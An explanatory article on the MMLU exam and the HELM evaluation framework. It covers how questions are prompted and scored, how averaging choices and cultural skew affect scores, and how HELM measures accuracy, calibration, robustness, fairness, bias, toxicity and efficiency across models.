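# MMLU and HELM as benchmarks for ranking frontier language models, and their limits

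## What MMLU and HELM are

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in 2020. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a software framework for testing language models under common conditions, with a set of public result tables. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released it in November 2022. HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026, and CRFM adds no new evaluations to the tables under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

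MMLU and HELM both serve as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. MMLU is a set of questions, while HELM is a way of running many sets of questions, including MMLU. A model can therefore have an MMLU score produced by HELM, another produced by its own developer, and a HELM score that doesn't include MMLU.

### One question and how a model answers it

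Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper that introduced HELM, take an anatomy question from MMLU as their running example:

> Which of the following terms describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state?

The options are (A) anabolism, (B) catabolism, (C) tolerance and (D) homeostasis. The benchmark's answer key marks D as correct.

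A language model takes in text, the prompt, and generates a continuation of it, the completion. It works in tokens, which are short units of text such as a word, part of a word or a single letter. At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Liang and colleagues treat the model as a black box that returns text and probabilities. They assume nothing about how its developer built it, so one test can cover very different systems.

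In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) turn each question into a prompt. The prompt starts with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about the subject, then gives the question and its lettered options, and ends with "Answer:" so that the most likely continuation is a letter. Their software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as the model's choice. In a hypothetical case, a model given the anatomy question assigns 0.46 to D, the correct answer, 0.21 to C, 0.08 to B, 0.05 to A, and the remaining 0.20 to tokens that are not option letters. D is the highest of the four, so the model gets the same credit as it would if it had given D a probability of 0.99.

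A prompt like this one, with instructions and a question but no solved examples, is called zero-shot. A few-shot prompt first gives some questions with their answers, and a five-shot prompt gives five. In the HELM version of the anatomy prompt, a solved question about the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, comes before the one about the body's normal state. The solved examples make it clear that a single letter should follow "Answer:". They only change the text the model has to continue and do not retrain it. MMLU sets aside five fixed examples per subject for this purpose.

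Whether a model needs that hint depends partly on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text, and a run of solved questions gives it a pattern to continue. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests; Bommasani, Liang and Lee, in *Language Models are Changing AI*, describe instruction tuning as fine-tuning with human feedback. Such a model may answer the anatomy question with a full sentence explaining that the term is homeostasis. A human examiner would accept this, but a program that checks for the letter D may not. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) report that Anthropic's Claude 3 models wrote complete sentences despite the solved examples, so they had to add an instruction to answer with only a single letter.

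The anatomy question only requires recall, but other MMLU questions take several steps. One sample question from high school mathematics is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26 and so on up to 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. Subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75, but the list includes both ends, so the answer is 76, option B. A model that must produce a letter immediately cannot write out these steps. With chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The question and the key stay the same, but the procedure is different, so scores with and without chain of thought are not directly comparable.

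Accuracy is the number of questions a model gets right divided by the number it had to answer. The HELM paper gives the example of a 0.571 accuracy on the anatomy subject, which means the model chose the correct option 57.1% of the time. Since every MMLU question has four options, blind guessing yields 25% on average. This chance level is the effective zero of the scale, so a model at 62.5% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Small samples can stray from that average. The smallest MMLU subjects have 100 test questions, on which a pure guesser would score between 17% and 33% about 95% of the time. A score of 31% in one such subject is therefore weak evidence that a model knows any of it, but 31% over the entire exam, which has more than 14,000 test questions, would be well above what luck could explain.

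### Question sets, harnesses and leaderboards

Much confusion about benchmark scores comes from using one name for three things. A question set is the questions and their answer key. An evaluation harness is the software that builds the prompts, queries the model and grades the answers. A leaderboard is a published table that compares many models' results, usually in ranked order.

HELM's software can run MMLU as one of its tests. The example for new users in Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the software's documentation page, has three short commands. The first runs ten philosophy questions from MMLU on GPT-2, an old OpenAI model; the second summarizes the results, and the third opens them in a web browser as a small private leaderboard. Changing the entry in the first command would run a different test. HELM calls a task with its data a scenario, so MMLU philosophy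 is a scenario, and so is a set of news articles for a model to summarize.

HELM is one of several harnesses. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) lists EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness and OpenAI's Evals as similar collections of tests. MMLU came with its own code and prompt format, but others don't have to use them, so two "MMLU scores" can come from the same questions run with different harnesses.

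The phrase "HELM score" has the opposite defect, because it fixes the harness and leaves the questions open. Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* gives separate settings for more than a dozen leaderboards, among them ones for medicine, for images and for Southeast Asian languages. Four of them show how far the contents can differ:

| Leaderboard | First release | What it runs | Share of MMLU |
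|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Classic | November 2022 | 42 scenarios, 16 of them core | 5 of 57 subjects |
| HELM Lite | December 2023 | Nine question sets, including mathematics, law, medicine and translation | 5 of 57 subjects |
| HELM MMLU | May 2024 | MMLU alone | All 57 subjects |
| HELM Safety | November 2024 | Five safety benchmarks | None |

HELM leaderboards also differ in what their scores measure. HELM MMLU reports accuracy. HELM Lite, at its launch, ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on a scenario, averaged over scenarios. GPT-4 ranked first. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) averages the results of tests on topics such as discrimination and harassment into a score between 0 and 1, where higher means less risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on that measure. A report that a model "scored 0.9 on HELM" could therefore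 mean that it answered 90% of exam questions correctly, that it beat 90% of other models on average, or that it rarely produced harmful text.

The leaderboard's name alone may not identify how a score was produced, since leaderboards have versions. HELM Classic originally ran each test three times with different solved examples, and later only once. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) carries a June 2026 correction about a bug in its first version. A usable citation gives the leaderboard and version, and for HELM Lite and HELM Classic it should also mention that "MMLU" covers five subjects: abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy.

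### Why researchers made them

MMLU was a response to tests that had become too easy. The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), a collection of language tasks, appeared in 2018, and within a year the top models had passed the human scores on it. Researchers then built a harder successor, SuperGLUE, and models essentially reached human level on it about a year after its release. Scores on tests of everyday common sense were also approaching human level. Hendrycks and colleagues, who created MMLU, thought the models were still well below people at understanding language overall, and inferred that the tests were missing something important.

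"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" proposed MMLU because existing tests left out much of what language models were trained on. By 2020 the training text included all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, with specialist material on medicine, law and physics that no existing test covered. MMLU would test subjects that people have to study, while the commonsense tests measured abilities that nearly every child has.

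MMLU also drops the usual practice of first giving each model a large bank of training questions. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people learn a subject mainly by reading and listening. For example, they note that fewer than 5,000 questions are available from the multistate bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers, and that nobody could plausibly learn all of the law from those. MMLU therefore tests what a model has already learned from general reading, with at most five solved examples per subject. The test was hard for the models of 2020. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model that year, scored 43.9%, and the smaller versions scored at about chance level.

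MMLU's multiple-choice format was a compromise. Some researchers wanted future tests to judge the text that models write, but free text is notoriously difficult to grade and had no standard measure. Four options and an answer key make grading easy and keep a grader's taste from affecting the score, but the model never has to produce an answer that isn't among the options.

HELM addressed a different problem, which was that developers had plenty of tests by 2022 but were reporting results on different ones, under different conditions. The HELM team reviewed the published evaluations of more than 40 models and found that the papers introducing Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no tests in common. For several other models, it found no public results at all. When two developers used the same test, they often used it differently. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense inference, some trained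 their model further for the task before testing it, while others only prompted it.

Liang and colleagues quantified this unevenness. The average model had results on just 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, a share they raised to 96.0% by running 30 models themselves. The 17.9% depends partly on the team's choice of scenarios. Several were tests on which nobody had yet evaluated any of the models, so a different selection would have given a different percentage. The cases in which models had no tests in common do not depend on that choice, and they show that a reader in 2022 who wanted to know which of two models was better often had no common measurement to consult. The developers were not necessarily at fault. T5, for example, came out before few-shot prompting was popular.

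HELM's remedy was to use the same scenarios and the same five-shot prompts for every model wherever possible, and to publish every prompt and completion. Besides accuracy, it measured things such as how much a model's answers worsen when the question contains typing errors.

### From a question to a rank

Common testing conditions matter because a model can score differently on the same questions when the conditions change. When Mai and Liang ran MMLU on 25 models in 2024, most of their scores were close to those the developers had published, but some differed by as much as 5.0 percentage points. Such differences can arise at any of several steps between posing a question and ranking the models.

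A benchmark ranking starts with a public set of questions and answers, such as the anatomy question about the body's normal state, whose listed answer is D. If a listed answer is wrong or a model saw the question in training, no later step corrects for it. The next step is the prompt, which includes the wording, the number of solved examples, and whether the model may reason in writing before answering. Grading then marks the output right or wrong, either by comparing the probabilities of the four letters or by finding the chosen option in the model's written text, which is called answer extraction. Averaging these marks gives an accuracy for each subject, such as anatomy, and combining the subjects gives one MMLU score. A leaderboard such as HELM Lite then combines results from MMLU and other scenarios to give each model one position.

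The last step is publication, when a developer or a leaderboard lists the score beside those of other models. A leaderboard that uses one harness throughout at least tests every model the same way. A developer's announcement may compare its own result with a rival's score from a different procedure. According to Mai and Liang, most developers did not report using an open-source harness for MMLU, and many gave too little detail about their prompts for an outsider to reconstruct them.

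## What MMLU asks and what its score measures

Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free sources on the web. Hendrycks and colleagues mention practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for graduate study, and for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others came from undergraduate courses and from exercises for readers of Oxford University Press books. Most of MMLU therefore consists of questions that other people wrote to examine students and professionals, and its coverage partly depends on what was free online. An exception is the moral scenarios subject, which includes questions from ETHICS, a dataset that several of the same researchers built to test whether models can predict common moral intuitions.

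The 57 subjects fall into four groups: 19 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), 13 in the humanities, 12 in the social sciences and 13 under "other", which is mostly medicine and business. Some subject names include a level (elementary, high school, college or professional). Psychology appears at two levels. The high school questions resemble those on American Advanced Placement exams, and the professional ones come from practice material for a psychologists' licensing exam.

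Hendrycks and colleagues divided the questions into three parts. The development set has 285 solved examples for few-shot prompts, and the validation set has 1,540 questions for choosing settings before the test. Only the test set produces the score. It has 14,079 questions according to the paper, but EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for another evaluation harness, counts 14,042 in the released files. The difference is too small to matter for a score. The files also contain 99,842 auxiliary training questions, according to TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test*, a catalogue entry for the dataset.

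### The first results

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. They also tested UnifiedQA, a smaller model already trained on other question-answering datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-3 with five solved examples and UnifiedQA with none.

| Model | Humanities | Social sciences | STEM | Other | Average |
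|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | 24.4 | 30.9 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 26.1 | 21.6 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 40.8 | 50.4 | 36.7 | 48.8 | 43.9 |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | 45.6 | 56.6 | 40.2 | 54.6 | 48.9 |

The largest GPT-3 model scored about a quarter of the way from random guessing to a perfect score. UnifiedQA did better with about a sixteenth of the parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning helps as well as size. The comparison cannot show whether UnifiedQA's extra training gave it more knowledge or more practice at answering questions, and the two models also differ in design and training text.

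The averages hide large differences between subjects. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects were STEM subjects that rely on mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the model had picked up facts more readily than procedures. It could expand PEMDAS, the American mnemonic for the order of arithmetic operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. It also scored low on professional law and moral scenarios. To improve on law, the team trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, on about 2,000 additional law questions and reached 32.8%. Further training on 1.6 million case summaries raised this only to 36.1%.

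Hendrycks and colleagues also conclude that GPT-3 learns subjects in an odd order, because it did better on college medicine (47.4%) and college mathematics (35.0%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%). The medicine result supports this conclusion, but the mathematics result is much weaker evidence, because college mathematics has only 100 questions and chance could easily produce a five-point gap.

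"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" also compares GPT-3's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its chosen option, with how often it was right. A well-calibrated model that averages 60% confidence in a subject gets about 60% of the answers right. Without solved examples, GPT-3's average confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects, and with examples by up to 14. Across subjects, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.63 without examples and 0.81 with them, so GPT-3 tended to be more confident where it was more accurate, but its confidence could still be too high or too low. When asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, for example, it chose 23 with 97.5% confidence, though the answer is 46, or 23 pairs. MMLU counts this error the same as a wrong answer given with low confidence, so users can't learn from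 the score when to trust a model.

### Averaging over questions or over subjects

There are two common ways to combine results from MMLU's 57 subjects into one score. The question-level average, or micro average, is the total number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions. The subject-level average, or macro average, is the mean of the 57 subject accuracies, with each subject weighted equally. The two averages can differ because the subjects range from 100 questions to 1,534.

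The largest is professional law. By EvalScope's counts it makes up 10.9% of the questions but, as one subject of 57, only 1.75% of a subject-level average. Suppose that model A gets 60% in law and 90% in every other subject, while model B gets 88% in everything:

| | Professional law | Each other subject | Question-level average | Subject-level average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 90% | 86.7% | 89.5% |
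| Model B | 88% | 88% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Because model A is weak in law, it loses 30 points on 1,534 of the 14,042 questions, which lowers its question-level average by 3.3 points. The subject-level average spreads the same 30 points over 57 subjects, so it falls by only 0.5 points. Model B leads on the question-level average and model A on the subject-level average, even though both averages are calculated from the same answers.

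MMLU scores can be averaged over questions or over subjects, but neither method's weights reflect a judgment about which knowledge matters most. Averaging over questions favors subjects with many questions, so law and moral scenarios together make up 17% of the score. Averaging over subjects gives business ethics the same weight as law, so one business ethics question counts about 15 times as much as one law question. It also gives more influence to small subjects, whose scores are noisier.

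Hendrycks and colleagues describe their averages as weighted, and the figures fit question-level averaging. Weighting GPT-3's four group scores by their numbers of questions gives 43.8%, close to the published 43.9%. Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* instead reports subject-level averages unless it states otherwise, and gives question-level scores separately, such as 85.4% for the largest Llama 3.1 base model. Comparing a developer's figure with the original GPT-3 result may therefore mix the two methods.

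Leaving subjects out changes the mix much more. The five subjects in HELM Lite and HELM Classic contain 514 questions, or 3.7% of the test set. These subjects include GPT-3's best and worst, but none from the humanities or medicine. Mai and Liang note that models often have different MMLU scores on HELM Lite and HELM MMLU because HELM Lite leaves subjects out.

### The two human scores

Hendrycks and colleagues report that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, got 34.5% of the questions right, only modestly better than guessing. The workers had no special training in the subjects, so their measured score is a poor guide to what an educated person could do in a familiar subject.

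The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate, since the researchers did not have a group of experts take MMLU. Where they could, they used the accuracy of a candidate at the 95th percentile on the exam the questions came from. This was about 87% for the medical licensing exam, the source of the professional medicine questions. Where they had no such information, they made what they call an educated guess.

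The 95th-percentile candidates in medicine, law and accounting are different people, so 89.8% describes a hypothetical panel with a strong candidate for every subject. The percentiles also come from real exams, whereas MMLU often uses practice questions, which may be easier or harder. A different cutoff, such as the median licensed professional, would have given a lower figure. Hendrycks and colleagues use 90% as expert level for every subject when they conclude that models fall short in all of them, although their own figure for medicine is lower.

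To measure a human baseline, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the model, with the same instructions, solved examples, response format and tools. It proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas MMLU's figure is for experts. *An Improved Traditional Chinese Evaluation Suite for Foundation Model* (2024) used real test-takers' answers to each question. The test-takers averaged 68.2%, and Qwen-72B, the best model in the comparison, scored 62.1%.

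A human baseline may be an estimate even when good exam data are available. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) used results from more than 25,000 teachers, but had them only as averages for whole exam papers. It assigned each question the average accuracy of the exam paper it came from, estimated a score of about 50% for a trainee teacher, and advised caution. Nobody had answered the full set of questions, because teachers usually take exams only in the subjects they teach. MMLU has the same problem on a larger scale, since few people have studied both virology and contract law.

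A model that scores 90% on MMLU has exceeded the estimated score for strong exam candidates. This does not show that it would outscore a group of specialists answering the same questions. Even a perfect specialist would lose some marks because of errors in the answer key.

### Recall, calculation and reasoning

In its benchmark description *MMLU*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, characterizes many of the questions as recall of facts, application of definitions or light reasoning. The sample questions in the original paper range more widely. One anatomy question tests recall of the embryological origin of the hyoid bone, a small bone in the neck.

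One college physics question in MMLU describes two wires of the same metal joined end to end, one with twice the length and half the cross-sectional area of the other. The free end of the long wire is at 8 volts, the free end of the short wire is at 1 volt, and the task is to find the voltage at the junction. Resistance is proportional to length and inversely proportional to cross-sectional area, so the long wire has four times the resistance. Four fifths of the 7-volt drop, or 5.6 volts, is therefore across that wire, which leaves 2.4 volts at the junction. The physics is elementary, but finding the answer takes several steps in the right order.

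In a professional law question, a salesman ignores a no-trespassing sign and an explosive charge buried in the driveway injures him. The candidate must decide whether he can recover damages from the owner. This requires both knowing the relevant legal rule and applying it to the facts, because the options attach different conditions to "yes" and "no". Some history questions instead supply a long passage and test how well the reader interprets it. In EvalScope's version of the test, the average five-shot prompt is about 13,400 characters long in high school European history, compared with about 1,050 in world religions.

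Several research teams have tried to sort this material by skill. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), a study of how knowledge and reasoning improve as models grow, kept 33 subjects as tests of knowledge. It excluded the other 24 because they relied on reasoning or it was unclear what they tested. The 33 subjects contain 52% of the test questions. Sorting whole subjects is crude because college physics is among the 33, so the wire problem counts as a test of knowledge.

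Other work scores each question separately. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) uses a scale from 0 for pure recall to 1 for multi-step reasoning. Its instructions add 0.5 for numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation step, and subtract 0.4 if the answer appears word for word in science textbooks. A question about putting four numbers in order gets 0.95, while one about a property owner's liability gets only 0.35, despite an accompanying explanation that it requires multi-step reasoning. The scale mostly measures quantitative reasoning, so a researcher who used it to divide up MMLU would undercount reasoning in law. *EvalTree* (2025) instead has a language model write a short phrase for the specific skill behind each MMLU question. These labels can help locate a model's weaknesses, but they do not give a single figure for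 how much of MMLU is reasoning.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes a logical fallacies question that mainly requires recalling the definition of an appeal to ignorance. The paper divides recall into memorization, which retrieves an exact string of text, and comprehension, which still works when the wording changes. A model can choose the right letter through memorization, comprehension or reasoning. A high MMLU score is good evidence that a model can select correct answers across many subjects, but the score alone cannot show which of these it used.

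### How much of the test is American or Western

MMLU's sources also affect whose knowledge it tests. For example, an accounting question about when a seller's implied warranty arises depends on the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of American commercial law. An excellent accountant trained in Kenya or Japan might not know it.

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) drew 50 questions at random from each MMLU subject, 2,850 in all, and worked with 200 annotators to label them. At least three people reviewed each question and marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a particular culture, a particular region or a dialect of English. A question received a label if at least half of its reviewers chose that label, and the researchers called any question with one or more labels culturally sensitive.

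By this definition, 792 questions, or 28%, were culturally sensitive. Among those with a single region label, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Among those with a single culture label, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and about three quarters of the Western questions required knowledge of the United States. Singh and colleagues once describe the whole 28% as requiring knowledge of Western cultures, which is an overstatement because the 28% includes questions about other cultures and regions. Their figures do clearly show that the United States dominates.

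The skew varies greatly by subject. According to the paper's table, 68% of the sampled humanities questions were culturally sensitive, compared with about 2% (23 of 950) in STEM. All 50 questions from moral scenarios received a label because their instructions refer to moral standards in the United States. The annotators also disagreed most on this subject.

The 28% figure gives every subject equal weight because the sample took the same number of questions from each. But the humanities make up 23% of the subjects and 34% of the questions, mainly because of law and moral scenarios. If the rates that Singh and colleagues found in each of their six subject groups hold for all the questions in that group, about 36% of the full test is culturally sensitive. An MMLU score averaged over all questions therefore probably depends more on culturally specific knowledge than the 28% figure implies.

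The skew matters most when developers translate MMLU to compare models in other languages, because a question about American law still tests American law when it is translated into Hindi. Singh and colleagues released Global MMLU, which contains the full test in 42 languages, using a mixture of professional, volunteer and machine translation. They ranked 14 models on all the annotated questions, then separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on those without cultural labels. Compared with the ranking on all annotated questions, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on those without cultural labels. In English the effect was small, with four models moving one place each on either part.

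These rank changes are weaker evidence of cultural bias than they look. The questions without labels make up 72% of the set used for the reference ranking, so a ranking based on them would be closer to the reference even if culture made no difference. The culturally sensitive part is smaller, which makes its rankings noisier. Also, 82% of it comes from the humanities and social sciences, so a model could move up because it is good at those subjects rather than because it knows more about the United States.

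Oddly, models scored higher on the culturally sensitive questions. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the subject mix, since the other questions include a large share of difficult science and medicine. Their smaller set, Global MMLU Lite, has 200 questions of each kind in each of 15 languages, spread more evenly across subjects. Models scored lower there on the culturally sensitive questions. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting scores for the two kinds separately, so that readers can see how much each contributes to a model's overall score.

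## How HELM evaluates a model

An MMLU score measures how well a model answers exam questions. Liang and colleagues designed HELM to also test how models perform at other kinds of work, whether their confidence is justified, and whether small changes in the input make their answers worse. They began with a taxonomy of the tasks and qualities that might be worth testing, then chose the part they had the resources to test. Readers can compare the taxonomy with that selection to see what HELM leaves out.

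### Choosing what to test

Each scenario in the taxonomy combines a task, a domain and a language. The task is what the model has to do, such as answer a question. The domain covers the text's genre, when it was written, and who wrote it or whom it is about. One scenario in the paper is answering questions about doctors' present-day clinical notes in English, and another is detecting toxic language in Arabic tweets from Egypt.

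To list the tasks, the team started from the subject areas of a major 2022 conference on language processing and kept those that ordinary users would encounter. It then selected 16 core scenarios:

| Task | Core scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 9 | MMLU; questions about the plots of books and films |
| Information retrieval | 2 | Ranking web passages by relevance to a query |
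| Summarization | 2 | Condensing a news article |
| Sentiment analysis | 1 | Judging whether a film review is positive |
| Toxicity detection | 1 | Flagging abusive comments on news sites |
| Other classification | 1 | Sorting bank customers' queries by topic |

More than half of the 16 core scenarios are question answering, so an average over them mostly reflects performance on that task. "Core" means only that the team applied its full range of metrics to these scenarios.

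A further 26 targeted scenarios each isolate a skill or a risk. One tests knowledge of single facts with prompts such as "The capital of France is". Another gives the model the opening of a paragraph from a bestselling book and measures how much of the original it reproduces word for word. Of all 42 scenarios, 21 were new or had not featured in mainstream evaluations of language models.

HELM's developers could not test every combination of task and domain, so they tried to cover each separately. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss problems that arise only when a particular task and domain are combined, such as poor toxicity detection on text by members of a marginalized group. Bommasani and colleagues list larger gaps in the first version, including languages other than English, newer uses such as copywriting, and measures of how people and models work together.

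### The seven metrics

The metrics came from a similar process. Liang and colleagues collected the qualities that AI conferences list as research topics, then kept those they could measure from a model's inputs and outputs alone. This excluded privacy, explainability and security, among others, because measuring them requires knowledge of how a developer built the model or how a company uses it. Seven metrics remained:

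| Metric | What it measures | Used on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the output is correct, or how closely it matches a reference answer | Yes |
| Calibration | How well the model's confidence matches how often it is right | Yes |
| Robustness | Accuracy under harmless changes to the input, such as misspellings | Yes |
| Fairness | Accuracy when the dialect or the people mentioned change | Yes |
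| Bias | Uneven mentions of social groups, and stereotypes about them, in generated text | No |
| Toxicity | How often generated text is hateful, violent or abusive | No |
| Efficiency | Energy and emissions from training, and time taken to respond | Yes |

HELM's 16 core scenarios and seven metrics make 112 possible pairs, and HELM measured 98 of them, or 87.5%. Eight of the missing pairs are bias and toxicity on MMLU and three other multiple-choice scenarios, where the model produces no text that could be biased or toxic. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarization scenarios.

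#### Calibration

HELM measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy with expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts a model's answers by confidence and divides them into ten equal groups, or bins. Within each bin it compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers, and then it averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all the bins. A small hypothetical case with ten answers and two bins shows how it works:

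| Bin | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five least confident answers | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Five most confident answers | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25. Without bins, the gap would be only 0.05, because the model's average confidence over all ten answers is 0.65 and its accuracy is 0.60. The model is too cautious on some questions and too sure on others, and these errors partly cancel in the average.

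A model can have a low ECE and still know little. On a four-option exam, a model that guesses every answer with 25% confidence and gets 25% right has an ECE of zero. HELM therefore also reports accuracy on the 10% of answers in which the model is most confident. This figure uses the confidence values only to rank the answers, so a model can do well on it even if the values are too high. It is useful to someone who plans to let a model handle the easy cases and send the rest to a person.

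#### Robustness and fairness

To measure robustness, HELM makes altered copies of each input, called perturbations, with changes such as common misspellings or different capitalization that don't affect the correct answer. It then takes the model's worst result across the versions of each question, so the model gets no credit for a question if it gets any version wrong.

This rule makes the robustness score stricter than an ordinary average. Suppose a model answers eight out of ten questions correctly when they contain misspellings and eight out of ten when their capitalization is changed, but misses different questions each time. Its average accuracy is 80%, but its worst-case accuracy is 60% because it answered only six questions correctly in both versions.

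A model could pass this test by ignoring details of the input, including ones that affect the correct answer. For two scenarios, yes-or-no questions and film reviews, HELM also uses contrast sets, in which people have edited the text so that the correct answer changes. For example, changing a few words might turn a positive review into a negative one, and the model should change its answer too.

HELM measures fairness with the same worst-case rule but different perturbations. The software replaces some Standard American English wording with African American English, or changes words that indicate the race or gender of a person in the text. These substitutions work on many datasets, but they start from text by or about one group. Liang and colleagues note that they miss more complex differences in how groups write. Where a dataset records who is speaking or whom a text describes, HELM also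 compares results between groups directly.

#### Bias, toxicity and efficiency

HELM's fairness metric measures how accurately a model works for different groups, while bias is measured in the text the model generates. The software counts how often this text mentions different groups and how often words for a group occur with stereotyped terms such as occupations, then compares these counts with an even split. An even split is a debatable standard for some tasks, because an accurate summary of a report on a men's football match will mostly mention men. Liang and colleagues suggest that future measures could separate a model's own bias from that of the documents it summarizes.

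HELM measures toxicity with Perspective API, an automated classifier. The team preferred it to newer detectors because other researchers had already studied its faults in detail.

HELM measures the efficiency of both training and use. Where developers had not published the energy used in training, the team estimated it by multiplying the number of chips by their power draw and the training time, then adding 10% for the data center's overhead. Response times are hard to compare because one provider may have faster chips or longer queues than another. HELM therefore estimates response time on the provider's own system with random delays removed and, for models whose architecture is public, also on standard hardware.

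### One question through the software

HELM represents the anatomy question about the body's ability to maintain its normal state as an instance, which contains the question, four possible answers and a tag marking "homeostasis" as correct. The instance does not yet include instructions to a model, so other researchers could use it with a different kind of prompt.

The next step, adaptation, turns the instance into a prompt by adding five solved examples and the lettered options. HELM uses the same five examples for every question in a run, so an unlucky choice can affect the whole score. HELM Classic originally repeated each run for this reason.

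The software then sends the model a request containing the prompt and some settings. For TruthfulQA, another multiple-choice scenario, the settings limit the answer to five tokens and stop it at the first line break. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero, so it always picks the most probable one. The model returns a completion, here ideally the letter D, along with its probability.

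Finally, the software compares the model's letter with the tagged answer to measure accuracy and uses the probability to measure calibration. Robustness and fairness are expensive to measure because altered copies of the question, perhaps with "following" misspelled, go through the same steps as separate requests.

The HELM paper's example output for the anatomy subject shows an accuracy of 0.571 and an ECE of 0.221. Accuracy falls to 0.551 under the robustness perturbations and 0.524 under the fairness ones. MMLU's own scoring would include only the 0.571 accuracy.

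### What the first 30 models showed

Liang and colleagues evaluated 30 models from 12 organizations. Anyone could download ten of the models, 17 were available through their developers' APIs, and the developers of the other three gave the team private access. The evaluation took 4,939 runs and 17.4 million queries. It cost $38,001 in commercial API fees and used about 19,500 GPU hours.

These runs raised average coverage of the core scenarios to 96.0%. Most of the remaining gaps arose because some models did not provide the probabilities that certain scenarios need. The team had no access to Google's PaLM or to DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, so it could identify the most accurate of the 30 models it tested but not the best model of 2022.

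OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate, with 57.0% on HELM's five MMLU subjects. Anthropic's model came second on MMLU with 49.8%. Across the core scenarios, it did nearly as well as a Microsoft and Nvidia model with ten times as many parameters. Liang and colleagues attribute these results to instruction tuning, since the OpenAI and Anthropic models had it and most of the others did not. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the models also differed in their training data and the developers had not disclosed how they did the tuning.

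#### Accuracy and calibration

More accurate models were not consistently better calibrated. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, accuracy and good calibration rose together across models, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, the more accurate models had larger calibration errors, with a correlation above 0.85. Both are multiple-choice tests that draw on common sense, so the relationship between accuracy and calibration differed even between similar tasks.

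The film reviews show what an accuracy score can leave out. The Chinese model GLM and the multilingual model BLOOM both judged roughly 95% of the reviews correctly, but GLM's calibration error was 0.18 and BLOOM's was 0.353. GLM's confidence would therefore have been a better guide to which judgments to double-check.

#### Accuracy and robustness

Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated in all scenarios, partly because HELM defines all three by counting correct answers to nearly the same questions. Liang and colleagues also attribute the correlation partly to their choice of measures.

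There were large exceptions. The Microsoft and Nvidia model was the third most accurate on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% under the robustness perturbations. Meta's OPT was 51.3% accurate at detecting toxicity in comments that mention Black people, and its accuracy fell to 8.8% under the perturbations. On comments that mention white people, its accuracy fell less, from 50.8% to 24.3%.

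Toxicity detection has two possible answers, so OPT's ordinary accuracy was about what guessing would give. A model that guessed independently on three versions of a comment would get all three right only 12.5% of the time. OPT's robust accuracy of 8.8% therefore shows that its answers were unstable, not that it was wrong about 91% of the comments in any one version. The difference between the two groups of comments is still a concern because ordinary accuracy concealed it.

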